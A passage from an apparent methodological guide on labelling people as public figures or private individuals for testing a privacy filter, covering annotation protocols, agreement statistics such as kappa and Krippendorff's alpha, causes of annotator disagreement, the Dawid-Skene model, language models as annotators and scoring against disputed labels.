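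High agreement shows that annotators applied the guidelines consistently, not that the guidelines are good. For example, annotators could consistently apply a rule based on follower counts even if it were a poor way to identify public figures. Röttger and colleagues add that even detailed guidelines leave gaps, which annotators fill with their own judgement.

*Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (Hou, 2024) reports a similar effect with 400 tweets. Two annotators who gave their own view of whether a tweet was toxic agreed on 76.5% of them, with a kappa of 0.52. Two others who were given detailed criteria agreed on 92.5%, with a kappa of 0.75. But the second pair were both trained linguistics students, while the first pair were a marketing student and a linguistics student, so their backgrounds may explain part of the gap. Heineking (2024) also reports higher agreement on trigger warnings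 with prescriptive instructions, but a language model played all the annotators, so this is weak evidence about people.

A larger experiment provides evidence against asking annotators only about facts and letting a program apply the policy. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet policy for apartments and a code for online comments. For each, they collected 2,000 images or texts, and 20 people labelled every item under each of two conditions. One group said whether three features were present, such as whether a dog was large, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a violation if a participant marked any of the three. The other group saw the rule, said whether the item broke it and then gave reasons.

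The group that had answered only factual questions produced more violation labels in all four settings. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and pets. The two groups gave significantly different labels to 63% of the most contentious meals. Telling the factual-question group the context, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school, did not remove the difference.

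A tester who asks annotators whether the producer "sought publicity" and "has influence", then works out his status from the answers, may therefore get a different label than one who asks them to apply the whole policy. The difference could also run in another direction than it does for rule violations, because calling someone a public figure doesn't accuse them of anything. Role labels such as "elected councillor" should be less affected, since they leave less room for interpretation than "large dog". The safest course is to ask annotators for both the facts and the final judgement, then examine the cases where the two conflict.

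A classifier has to follow one policy, so its main labels should be prescriptive. A descriptive survey of the borderline cases is also useful because it shows where the policy departs from what readers expect. Röttger and colleagues warn that leaving the choice between the two approaches unstated produces labels that neither record a range of opinions properly nor apply one rule consistently.

### A labelling protocol

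1. **Fix the evidence.** Give every annotator the same packet for each case. It should contain the text, the topic, the date, and saved copies of a few sources about the person. The Dr. Luke judges disagreed about whether he had been chosen for *American Idol*, and a shared packet would at least have exposed that as a dispute about facts.

2. **Run a training round.** Annotators label practice cases separately, compare answers and discuss the differences, and the tester then revises the policy. *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) suggests 40 to 50 documents and at least two experts. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a project on arguments with unstated premises, Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of chance-corrected agreement, rose from 0.018 to 0.454 over three training rounds. The first improvement came when annotators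 had to write out each argument's premises and conclusion. Practice cases should stay out of the final test set, because the annotators have already discussed the answers.

3. **Collect independent labels.** Nobody should see another annotator's answer or the classifier's answer first. The researchers behind *The BD-LSC Dataset* (2026), which tracks changes in word meanings, calculated agreement from two independent sets of labels before a third person settled the disputes. Agreement measured after a discussion partly reflects how persuasive the participants were.

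4. **Ask for a reason and a confidence rating.** The annotator gives a label, names the rule that decided it and says how sure they are. Someone who labels the teacher private because she never sought attention has applied a different rule from someone who thinks the coverage is too old. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes recording which guideline annotators relied on, but warns that people asked for both a label and a guideline may choose the label first and find a guideline to fit. Even then, the stated reason tells the tester which rule to examine. The confidence rating helps separate firm disagreements from guesses.

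5. **Adjudicate, but keep the original votes.** A designated decider or a discussion produces a final label, which the tester stores alongside every annotator's first answer, reason and confidence. *Sebastian, Basti, Wastl?!* (2024), a dataset of names in Bavarian dialect, includes the individual annotations as well as the adjudicated ones. Vote totals alone are not enough. As *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) points out, they lose patterns specific to one annotator, such as a person who labels every businessman public.

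The training round can't remove every unclear rule. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50 pilot items to revise its guidelines, then had five people label each item. It argues that the remaining disagreements were genuine, partly because all five annotators chose different labels in only about 1% of cases. That check doesn't work when the only labels are "public" and "private", because five people can't all choose different ones. The annotators' stated reasons are a better guide, since people who cite the same rule but choose opposite labels have probably found a gap in it.

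Long sessions also cause errors. The enthymeme project found one annotator's work inconsistent, particularly towards the end of a set, and left that person out of the final round. Short batches and a few repeated cases would help a tester notice such inconsistency early.

Finally, the tester should publish the full instructions. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), an audit of language-processing papers, counts guidelines as available only if readers can get the actual instructions, not just a paragraph describing the task.

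### How searching and recognising a name change the answer

Without a fixed packet, annotators may judge the same person on different information. An annotator who reads only that a teacher lost her temper in a car park will probably call her private. One who searches for her name will find the video and the newspaper stories, and may call her public. Search results also change over time, so a later annotator might learn that she has joined the council and apply that fact to a text written years earlier.

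Annotators who lack information often invent it without noticing. Arora and colleagues trained theirs in pairs, with each pair labelling 100 posts and discussing their disagreements. Some disagreements depended on what each person had imagined about the sender, the recipient or the conversation. The team split its main question in two, asking whether a post would be gendered abuse if it targeted a person of a marginalised gender and whether it would be if it did not. Somebody labelling a request for the nurse's work history might similarly imagine a worried patient or an obsessive fan, so the test case should include who is asking or a note that this is unknown.

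Whoever assembles a fixed packet can influence the label. Five articles about the producer's hit songs make him look more public than five business records would. The tester should write down the search terms, the cut-off date and the rule for choosing sources, and use them for everyone. For the councillor, the search should cover the local paper, because searching only national news would make most local officials look private.

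Recognising a name has a similar effect, and a packet alone can't prevent it. *Entity-Level Sentiment* (2024) describes the problem in a project that labelled texts as positive or negative about a person. Annotators tended to disagree when a neutral text named someone with a well-known good or bad reputation, presumably because some of them relied on what they already knew about the person.

A tester can measure how annotators' prior knowledge of a person affects their labels by asking whether they had heard of the person before reading the packet. A stronger test is to give half the annotators the person's real name and the other half an invented one, with every other identifying detail changed to match. If only the first half label a retired actor as public, her name is affecting the label, and the tester can decide whether the policy should allow that. The policy might reasonably count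 fame, but then the packet should contain evidence of it, so that the label doesn't depend on which films an annotator has seen.

Annotators should set the status label from the full packet, even though a privacy filter gets only the text, because the councillor holds public office whether or not the text mentions it. Another group can then label the text alone, with "not enough information" as an option. If the filter mislabels the councillor and the text-only group couldn't tell her status, the mistake came from missing information rather than a misreading of the text.

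### Separate answers or team consensus

*The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (Pilán, Lison and colleagues, 2022) shows how long careful labelling of personal information can take. The researchers paid twelve Oslo law students to annotate a set of 1,268 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, marking the words someone would have to mask to hide one named person's identity. The students first labelled the same cases and used the guidelines to resolve their differences. The researchers then gave them cases from countries whose language they knew. The work took about 800 hours, or roughly 22 minutes each time a student annotated a case.

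Pairs of students also reviewed 43% of the annotated documents. They saw a version with the chosen words masked, and when in doubt they searched the web to check whether they could still identify the person. The guidelines told them to treat anything typically found online as public knowledge, apart from the court judgment itself. In TAB this rule increases protection, because an attacker could use the same facts to identify someone. Annotators on a public-figure test might use it to reduce protection, reasoning that a woman whose address is online must be a public figure. Their instructions should say that having personal information online doesn't make someone a public figure.

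TAB's test section has an average of 4.4 annotators per document. Pilán and colleagues keep each annotator's choices separate because several answers can be right. If a text gives a man's birth year, employer and village, hiding any one of these might be enough to protect him, so two student annotators could mask different words and both succeed. On average, a student masked 68% of the marked items, with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points between students.

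Disagreement about whether someone is a public figure usually means something different. If one annotator calls the producer public and another calls him private on the same topic and date, a classifier can't satisfy both, and the policy may favour one of them. A tester should still follow TAB in keeping the answers separate, but shouldn't assume that every answer is valid, since an annotator may have overlooked, for example, that the councillor holds office.

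Veitch, Shem and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Privacy, Neglecting Harms*, took the opposite approach. They analysed 257 privacy incidents described in news articles from 2024 and coded, among many other things, whether each victim was a "person of notoriety". Their codebook defines this as an entity with broad recognition in one or more communities, and everyone else is coded as a person. Two teams of three researchers coded the incidents first, discussing and adjusting codes as they went. All six then revisited some of the incidents together, and two researchers checked the whole set.

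They report no inter-rater reliability, a measure of how often people coding separately would agree, because they consider such measures incompatible with working by consensus. For the earlier step of choosing articles, a second person did recheck about a twelfth of the search results, and agreement ranged from 91.7% to 99.4% depending on the news source. Agreement this high was easy to reach, since only 84 of the 1,858 articles found in *The New York Times* passed the selection, and two people who rejected everything would have agreed perfectly.

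There is a good case for consensus coding in research like this. The team was still working out its categories, and votes cast before a rule changes are hard to compare with later ones. Discussion also catches misreadings that a majority vote could preserve, and it lets someone who knows a case explain it to the others. Veitch and colleagues wanted a shared understanding of how privacy harms happen, and three rounds of discussion may be more useful for that than an agreement score.

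For a test set, though, consensus removes the information a tester most needs, which is how the annotators voted before they discussed each case. "Broad recognition within a community" could include the producer, the councillor and perhaps the teacher, and a reader can't tell whether the six researchers found such people easy to label or argued about each one. A reader also can't tell whether a senior member persuaded the rest, or estimate what another team would have decided. Veitch and colleagues report that 21.2% of the attacks in their data involved notable people or people doing something noticeable, and offer this as a sign that newsworthy victims did not dominate their sample. Without the first votes, a reader can't tell how much a different reading of "notoriety" would change that figure.

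Testers can get most of the benefits of both independent labelling and group discussion by having everyone submit a label before the discussion starts. Each person has to read the case anyway, so this adds little work, and the team can still reach a consensus afterwards.

### How many annotators a soft label needs

When annotators apply a detailed policy, two or three independent labels and an adjudicator may be enough for each case. A soft label, the share of annotators who chose each answer, needs many more annotators if it is meant to estimate how a wider group would split. Its standard error, the typical error from chance in who took part, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true share in the wider group and n is the number of annotators.

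The error is largest when opinion is evenly divided, which is also when a soft label is most useful. Suppose exactly half of all readers think the nurse is a public figure:

| Annotators | Standard error | Chance that at least 80% give the same label |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 37.5% |
| 20 | 0.11 | 1.2% |
| 50 | 0.07 | Under 0.01% |

With five annotators, more than a third of the people on whom annotators in general are evenly split would look fairly clear, with votes of 4 to 1 or 5 to 0. Five votes can suggest that a case is disputed, but they can't distinguish a 50% split from a 70% one, which fifty votes can do fairly well. TAB's average of 4.4 annotators is enough to show that annotators chose differently, but not to estimate how common each choice would be.

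Röttger and colleagues say that representing a population's views on each item takes dozens, if not hundreds, of annotators. They cite a study that used 641 people but covered only 15 examples. A tester can limit the number of judgements needed by collecting extra ones only for borderline people. In the earlier example with 240 borderline cases and 160 clear ones, five annotators per case gives 2,000 judgements. Using 20 annotators for each borderline case and keeping five for each clear one raises the total to 5,600, and using 50 for each borderline case raises it to 12,800.

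The formula also assumes that the annotators are a random sample of the group whose opinion the tester wants. Fifty readers from the councillor's own town would give a precise estimate of opinion there, but that estimate could be badly wrong for readers elsewhere.

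## Measuring disagreement and finding its causes

Two annotators who agree on 85% of a test set may sound reliable, but the figure means little if most of the people in it are obviously private. Suppose a lawyer and a moderator independently label the same 200 people:

| | Moderator says public | Moderator says private | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer says public | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Lawyer says private | 20 | 150 | 170 |
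| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The two annotators agreed on 170 of the 200 people, or 85%, but 150 of those were people both called private. Of the 50 people at least one annotator called public, they agreed on only 20.

### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond what luck would produce. The lawyer says "public" for 15% of the people and the moderator for 20%. If both kept those rates but handed out their labels at random, they would both say "public" for 0.15 × 0.20 = 3% of people and both say "private" for 0.85 × 0.80 = 68%. Chance alone would therefore give them 71% agreement. The formula is:

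kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.14 / 0.29, or about 0.48. *Annotations and tasks*, a set of university lecture slides (O'Connor, 2025), describes kappa as a position between chance agreement at 0 and full agreement at 1, so the lawyer and the moderator were about halfway between the two.

The same 85% agreement would give a higher kappa if both classes were equally common. If each annotator labelled half of the people "public", chance agreement would be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50%, and kappa would be 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70.

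Kappa depends on the mix of people, so it is easy to inflate by accident. If the tester adds 100 presidents and film stars, all of whom both annotators call public, agreement rises from 85% to 90% and kappa rises from 0.48 to 0.80, although the annotators still disagree about the same 30 people.

Calculating kappa for each stratum avoids this problem, but kappa can be misleadingly low when almost everyone in a stratum has the same label. If two annotators label 100 national politicians and each mistakenly calls a different one private, they agree on 98 of the 100, yet kappa is about −0.01, slightly below the level expected by chance. A tester should therefore publish the full table of answers for each stratum alongside kappa.

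Kappa is also imprecise in small samples. A common approximation for its standard error is √(observed × (1 − observed) / n) / (1 − chance), which is about 0.09 for the 200 people. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.31 to 0.65, so a second pair of annotators with a kappa of 0.55 would not clearly be more consistent than the first.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa compares two annotators on cases both have labelled. A larger project may have 30 annotators who each label only some of the cases. Krippendorff's alpha suits such data because, as *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021) explains, it works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. It also works with ordered scales, where a tester can count one versus five as a bigger disagreement than one versus two.

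Alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Here is a small example with gaps:

| Person | Labels received | Share of pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|
| President | Public, public, public | 0 |
| Music producer | Public, private | 1 |
| Viral teacher | Private, private, public | 2/3 |
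| Town councillor | Public, public | 0 |
| Plumber | Private, private | 0 |

The tester calculates the observed disagreement by averaging the last column, weighting each person by the number of labels they received, which gives (2 × 1 + 3 × 2/3) / 12 = 0.33. For the expected disagreement, the tester pools all 12 labels, seven "public" and five "private". Of the 66 possible pairs, 7 × 5 = 35 disagree, or 0.53. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.33 / 0.53, or about 0.37. Someone with only one label would be left out, because there would be nothing to compare it with.

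Alpha is 0.48 for the lawyer and the moderator, the same as kappa to two decimal places. The two measures differ more when one annotator uses the "public" label much more often than the other, because alpha estimates chance agreement from everyone's pooled labels, while Cohen's kappa uses each annotator's own rate.

### What 677 people thought was private

*LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes, 2025) reports the largest available comparison of ordinary people's judgements about privacy in text. In the study, 677 people from 45 countries rated 250 texts, including medical questions, work emails, anonymous confessions, restaurant reviews and tweets. Each person rated 20 texts on a five-point scale from "harmless" to "extremely private", so each text received about 55 ratings. The researchers used alpha to measure agreement because each person rated only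 a small share of the texts.

Overall alpha was only 0.39, while average agreement between pairs of participants was 0.54. The overall figure is probably more reliable, because pairs had fewer than two texts in common on average, which is very little to base a pairwise score on.

Agreement also varied between groups:

| Participants from | Number of people | Alpha within the group | Average rating |
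|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 69 | 0.49 | 2.4 |
| Europe | 287 | 0.45 | 2.4 |
| Oceania | 24 | 0.44 | 2.2 |
| South America | 26 | 0.41 | 2.2 |
| Asia | 35 | 0.39 | 2.4 |
| Africa | 236 | 0.31 | 2.4 |

Men agreed with each other slightly more than women did (0.42 against 0.37). Age made little difference, with every group between 0.36 and 0.41. The 51 people with doctorates agreed least, at 0.22, while groups with other levels of education scored between 0.40 and 0.44. Some of these groups are too small to give much confidence in their scores.

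The last column of the table shows why low agreement within a group is not evidence that the group has its own standard. African participants disagreed with each other much more than European participants did, but the two groups gave the same average rating. A tester looking only at the alphas might wrongly conclude that Africans and Europeans needed separate labels.

The study measured how sensitive people found a text, not whether they considered somebody a public figure. It also told participants that privacy is subjective and that there were no wrong answers, which encourages disagreement. Annotators applying a detailed label policy should reach agreement above 0.39, though nobody seems to have measured this for public-figure labels.

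### Five causes and how to test for them

Annotators may disagree because of slips, missing facts, a vague policy, different policies or different values. Each cause calls for a different response, so a tester can't work out what to fix from an alpha of 0.39 alone.

The amount of disagreement is an unreliable guide to its cause. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) points out that the reasoning is often circular. People conclude from annotators' disagreement that the task is subjective, then use its subjectivity to explain the disagreement. Checking whether the task is subjective takes new evidence, such as a second round of labelling.

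A **slip** is a label that the annotator would withdraw on a second look, perhaps after misreading a sentence. Giving annotators the same cases again a few weeks later, without their earlier answers, provides an estimate of how often they slip. If the lawyer and the moderator each change their answers on 4% of people, random slips at that rate would make them disagree with each other on about 4%, which is only about a quarter of their 15% disagreement. Slips may explain even less than that, since people also change their answers on cases where they are undecided.

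Meisenbacher and colleagues used a simpler check. They included two survey questions that told participants which answer to select, and excluded the eight submissions that failed at least one. This catches people who aren't reading but not a careful annotator who makes one mistake.

Explanations can also reveal slips. Gruber and colleagues describe a method in which annotators explain their labels, then judge in a second round whether the explanations are valid. If an annotator rejects their own explanation, the original label was probably a slip.

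Annotators may disagree because some of them are missing facts. One may know that a woman sits on the town council, while another has seen only her complaint about a parking fine. A tester can check for this by having new annotators relabel the disputed cases, giving a random half of them the original evidence and the other half more evidence. The comparison is needed because some labels would change on a second attempt anyway. If disagreement falls only among the annotators given more evidence, missing facts are the likely cause.

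Annotators may disagree because the policy is vague. Two annotators could read the same trade magazine interviews with a producer and disagree about whether they count as "substantial" news coverage under Meta's rules. When annotators cite the same rule for opposite labels, the tester can rewrite the rule, add a worked example and randomly assign the old or new version to fresh annotators. If annotators disagree less with the new version, the old one was unclear, but the new rule may still be wrong.

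Annotators can disagree because they follow different rules, even when each rule is clear. When Meisenbacher and colleagues asked participants how they had decided, some said they looked for names and other identifying details, while others went by topic and treated mental health as private. One participant rated every text harmless if its author could not be identified. Two careful annotators could therefore give opposite ratings to an anonymous account of a mental breakdown.

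A tester can look for this by comparing disagreement within and between groups. Suppose ten lawyers and ten moderators label the teacher and the former reality-show nurse:

| | Lawyers | Moderators | Pairs of lawyers who disagree | Pairs of moderators who disagree | Mixed pairs who disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1 public, 9 private | 8 public, 2 private | 20% | 36% | 74% |
| Nurse | 5 public, 5 private | 5 public, 5 private | 56% | 56% | 50% |

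Most of the disagreement about the teacher is between the professions, which suggests that they have different standards. Profession explains none of the disagreement about the nurse. One case could be due to chance, so the tester should repeat the comparison over many people, then randomly shuffle the labels "lawyer" and "moderator" a few thousand times. If the shuffled groups rarely produce a gap as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

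The same method works for groups based on the rules annotators cite, which may matter more than their jobs.

**Different values.** Even with the same facts and the same policy, some people care more about protecting the teacher and others more about the public's right to discuss how she behaves. To separate this cause from the previous one, the tester gives everyone the full policy and asks whether it makes her a public figure and whether she should count as one. If nearly everyone agrees on the first question but the group is split on the second, their values differ. More training won't resolve that split and shouldn't be used to hide it.

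If annotators also stay split on the first question, either the policy is still unclear or some of them are letting their values override it. Only the reasons they give for their answers can help show which.

### How much of the disagreement is error

One recent study sorted individual labels by the cause of disagreement. Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, studied how people interpret the unstated connection between two neighbouring pieces of text, such as cause or contrast. Crowd workers had chosen a connecting word or phrase that fitted between them, and the researchers translated each choice into one of 17 labels. They then examined 100 passages that the same three workers had labelled, which gave them 300 labels to sort:

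| Category | Share of the 300 labels |
|---|---|
| Matched at least one other worker | 35% |
| The passage was ambiguous | 31% |
| The passage was hard to process, or contained a subtle clue that some workers missed | 15% |
| Annotation error | 11% |
| Task design | 8% |

Errors made up about a sixth of the labels that matched nobody else's, while ambiguity accounted for nearly half. In one ambiguous passage, a man lowers a window, rain is falling and he regrets not having an umbrella. Two workers read it in different but reasonable ways. One linked the events as happening at the same time, while the other, who focused on the rain, thought the point was that the man had opened the window despite it.

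Some of the ambiguity arose because workers saw only one or two sentences on either side of a passage, so those reading an extract from a novel had to imagine how the characters were related. Task design caused disagreement when the right label was available but its connecting word sounded unnatural in the sentence. A tester could cause the same problem by offering only "public" and "private" to someone who wants to answer "public, but only on council business".

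The 11% is a rough estimate even for this task. The researchers called a label an error when they couldn't justify it, so a more imaginative team might have found fewer errors. They also counted any matching labels as agreement, even though two workers can make the same mistake. This matters more for a public-figure test set, because two people guessing at random between "public" and "private" agree half the time, while two people guessing among 17 options would rarely agree.

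Yung and colleagues also found that a consistent preference is easier to predict than a reaction to uncertainty. They trained a model to imitate individual workers, and it learned that one favoured contrasts and another favoured causes. It did worse with two workers who often chose "no relation", because they tended to choose it when a passage was difficult. An annotator who labels many people private may likewise have a strict standard, or may just choose "private" when unsure. Asking for confidence ratings, as in the labelling protocol, would help distinguish these two cases.

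A tester could repeat the sorting exercise on 100 people whose labels are disputed, preferably with two reviewers who assign causes independently. The resulting percentages would be more useful than those from sentence connections, and the agreement between the reviewers would show how reliably people can identify the causes.

### The Dawid-Skene model

A majority vote gives a careless annotator as much influence as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a way to estimate each annotator's error rates without an answer key. They were studying errors in patient records where the true answer was unavailable.

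The model assumes that every case has one true label, which nobody can see. It describes each annotator with a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each answer for each true label. The calculation then goes back and forth between the cases and the annotators:

1. Make a first guess at the true labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as provisionally correct, and estimate how common each label is and how often each annotator gets each label wrong.
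3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability that each case is public or private.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the calculation estimates that 20% of people are public figures. Annotators A and B each say "public" for 90% of public figures and 10% of private individuals. Annotator C says "public" for 60% of public figures and 40% of private individuals, which is only slightly better than guessing. For a new person, A says "private" while B and C say "public".

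The score for "public" is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.0108. The score for "private" is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.0288. Dividing each by their sum gives a 27% chance that the person is public and a 73% chance that the person is private. The model's result differs from the majority vote because A and B cancel out, C adds little, and private individuals are more common.

The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) explains that some models treat disagreement as a sign of unreliable annotators rather than an ambiguous case. These models are useful when a question has one answer, such as whether someone held elected office on a certain date, but they can go wrong when annotators disagree about the standard.

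Suppose seven ordinary readers and three lawyers label 100 local officials. The readers call the officials private because they have never heard of them, while the lawyers call them public because they hold office. The model starts from the majority vote, which labels all 100 private. It then estimates that the lawyers make many errors and gives their answers less weight, which raises the estimated probability that the officials are private. If the policy follows American law, the lawyers were right, and the model has mislabelled the officials and underestimated the lawyers' accuracy.

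Something similar happens with real data. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) applied Dawid-Skene to two datasets in which many people had judged whether chatbot conversations were safe. Although raters often disagreed, the model was over 99% certain of its label for 98% of conversations in the dataset with more than 100 ratings per conversation, and for 92% in the other. It estimated that raters correctly recognised a safe conversation only 50–61% of the time, so it treated people who often answered "safe" as little better than guessers.

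Kohli also ran the model on random samples of ten ratings per conversation from the larger set. On a standard measure of distance between distributions, the model's labels were about 13 times as far from the full group's split as a count of the ten votes was. Kohli acknowledges that this comparison assumes the split is what matters. If each conversation had one correct answer, moving away from the raw votes could be an improvement.

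An extension called GLAD, described in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), adds a difficulty score for each case. An annotator then loses less credit for mislabelling a hard case than an easy one. But GLAD still assumes that even a hard case has one true label, so it doesn't solve the problem with the lawyers.

A better fix is to allow each group its own true label, as the model in *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) does. The model separately estimates how often each annotator answers without regard to the case. It was tested in simulations with 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority. As the two groups disagreed about more of the cases, Dawid-Skene and four other methods remained accurate about the majority's view but got worse at recovering the minority's. The new model recovered both fairly well. Its estimates of annotators' competence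 correlated at 0.81 with their true competence, compared with 0.58 for a similar model that assumed one true label.

The simulated annotators suited the method because they followed their group's standard whenever they paid attention. With real ratings, the method improved predictions of what people found polite but made no significant difference to predictions of what they found offensive. It also needs enough people from each group. In the simulations, five labels per case gave 92% accuracy for a minority making up 30% of annotators, but a 10% minority needed more than 15 labels per case. If the three lawyers matter, having lawyers label every case costs less than recruiting more annotators at random.

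### Whether models can replace annotators

Meisenbacher and colleagues paid £2,031 for their human ratings. They also had 13 language models rate each of the 250 texts five times, at an estimated cost of under $20. This difference in cost will tempt testers to use models instead of human raters.

The larger models matched the average human rating well, but agreed with individual people only about as much as people agreed with each other. *Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models*, a follow-up with a newer model, found the same pattern. The alpha between Mistral Large 3 and the human average was 0.716, but with individual people it averaged 0.50. For a much smaller model trained on Mistral's ratings, the alphas were 0.737 and 0.51.

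Averaging 55 ratings removes most of the quirks of individual raters, so the average is easier to match than any one rater. The result therefore does not show that these models judge privacy better than people do. A fairer comparison would measure how well one person matches the average of everyone else. The result does suggest that a capable model can estimate the average person's view of a text, but not that it would reveal a 50–50 split over the nurse.

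The models also gave less varied reasons than people. Nearly all of their explanations discussed how sensitive the information was and how easily someone could identify the writer, closely matching the scale in their instructions. People also mentioned embarrassment, possible harm and what they would want in the writer's place. A tester who used only models would miss many of these differences in policy and values.

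Models can agree closely with each other and still be wrong. The three OpenAI models in the study had an alpha of 0.98, but all three gave the 25 tweets an average rating of 1.0, with no variation, while people gave them 1.6. Some of that gap is unavoidable because nobody could rate a text below 1, but it could not be detected from the models' agreement. Agreement also depends on the choice of models, and was much lower among the smallest open models, at 0.13.

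These models are now several generations old, but newer evidence supports the same conclusion. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models as judges of text. Models of both types agreed with each other more than with the human labels, and they tended to make the same errors. The pattern persisted in more capable versions from the same companies. The study could not determine how much of it came from similar training, overly literal reading or disagreement among the human raters, so some of the apparent errors may have been reasonable answers.

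*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were more likely to share errors if they had the same developer or underlying architecture, or if they were individually more accurate. Choosing the best available models therefore doesn't ensure that their errors are independent, and choosing them from different companies only partly helps.

When two models share more of their mistakes, they agree more often, but the labels they agree on are more likely to be wrong. Suppose each model mislabels 10% of people. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about 1% of people and they will agree on 82%, so about 1.2% of the labels they agree on will be wrong. If they instead share most of their mistakes and are both wrong about 6% of people, they will agree on 92%, but about 6.5% of those labels will be wrong.

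Dawid-Skene can make this worse, because it assumes that annotators' errors are independent once the true label is known, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains. If five models are each right 90% of the time and all say "private", the calculated odds that they are right are 59,049 to 1, assuming both labels are equally common. If the five always make the same mistakes, as they may with obscure officials, the true odds are 9 to 1.

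When building Privacy Filter, OpenAI had a model from the GPT-5 family annotate public training data that had no labels. The model did this under four conditions, which combined two prompt formats with two reasoning settings, medium and high. One format required a structured list of positions, and the other required tags inserted into the text.

This is a sensible way to catch some errors. If a name gets a label under one format but not the other, somebody should look at it again. But the four runs aren't independent, because they all use the same model. If the model tends to label every company director a public figure, it will probably do so under all four conditions. The model card doesn't report how often the four sets of labels agreed or how OpenAI combined them.

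OpenAI's later review of its test data shows why a model needs checking separately for each kind of decision. GPT-5.4 reviewed unlabelled text in PII-Masking-300k, and human reviewers agreed with all 100 of the decisions they checked. When a model examined items that the dataset had labelled but the filter had missed, it agreed with people only 85% of the time, so OpenAI didn't use those decisions. Even agreement on all 100 decisions doesn't rule out errors, since a model that was wrong 3% of the time would still pass a check of 100 random cases about one time in 20.

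For a public-figure test set, the equivalent is to compare a model's labels with human annotators' labels within each stratum, separately for people the annotators label public and people they label private. The model should preferably come from a different developer than the classifier under test, so that the two are less likely to share mistakes. Gruber and colleagues consider it an open question whether models are reliable annotators, and add that models lack accountability.

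A model might still learn to predict which people annotators will disagree about, but it needs human votes to learn from. Kohli trained language models on 2,179 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. The correlation between a model's uncertainty and human disagreement was 0.64 after training on the full split of votes, compared with 0.49 after training on majority labels alone. Most of the improvement required 20 to 50 annotators per pair, although about ten were enough to roughly match the overall distribution of votes.

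For now, models are most useful for finding careless mistakes in human labels and for checking people whose status is clear. Human annotators should still label every borderline person and a random sample of the people the models agree on.

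## Scoring a classifier when the labels are disputed

Suppose a text mentions the music producer's divorce. Thirty annotators read the same packet about him and say whether he is a public figure on that topic. None of the five lawyers calls him public, because the divorce has nothing to do with the work he promotes. Two of the five moderators call him public, citing his press coverage, and so do 15 of the 20 ordinary readers, who are impressed by his dozen hits. A classifier gives a 40% probability that he is public. How good that answer is depends on what the tester compares it with.

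### Ways of combining the votes

When every vote counts equally, "public" gets 17 votes out of 30, or 57%, so it is the majority label. If the tester instead gives each group equal weight, the share for "public" is (0% + 40% + 75%) / 3, or 38%, and the label becomes "private".

Neither method is neutral. Counting individual votes gives the readers two thirds of the influence, perhaps only because readers cost less to hire than lawyers. Weighting the groups equally gives each lawyer four times as much influence as each reader. The tester could also give each group one vote, which labels the producer private by two to one, or require a two-thirds majority to label anyone public, which also labels him private. The tester should choose the rule before seeing any votes, because afterwards it is too easy to pick the one that makes a favoured classifier look good.

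The rule also has to cover missing votes. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, Ohman and Koufakou (2026) had three people mark the emotions in 1,677 sentences of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. One labelled only about a tenth of the sentences. When blanks were counted as "no emotion", that annotator's agreement (F1) with each of the others was about 0.08. On the sentences the annotator had labelled, it was 0.38 with one and 0.39 with the other. If a public-figure test counts blanks as "private", an annotator who skips hard cases will appear to think almost everybody is private.

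### Five possible targets

| Target | Question it answers | Target for the producer | Result for the classifier's 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | What would most of these annotators say? | Public by headcount, private with equal groups | Wrong by headcount, right with equal groups |
| Adjudicated label | What does the policy require, in the decider's view? | Private | Right |
| One group's standard | Would this group accept the answer? | Private for lawyers, public for readers | Right for lawyers, wrong for readers |
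| Soft label | How divided are the annotators? | 57% or 38% public | 17 points too low, or 2 too high |
| "Disputed" class | Should a person decide this case? | Disputed | Right only if the classifier refers him |

The table assumes that the classifier answers "public" above 50%, that the policy follows American law, and that the adjudicator agrees with the lawyers.

A majority label is easy to explain, but it treats a 17–13 split the same as a unanimous vote. An adjudicated label suits software that must follow one policy, though it may depend on who adjudicates. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of errors in medical text, observes that adjudication usually happens once and people treat it as final. Its researchers gave some cases to two adjudicators because medical experts sometimes disagree. If two adjudicators of a public-figure test disagreed about 8% of people, a two-point difference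 between classifiers' scores might depend on which adjudicator the tester hired.

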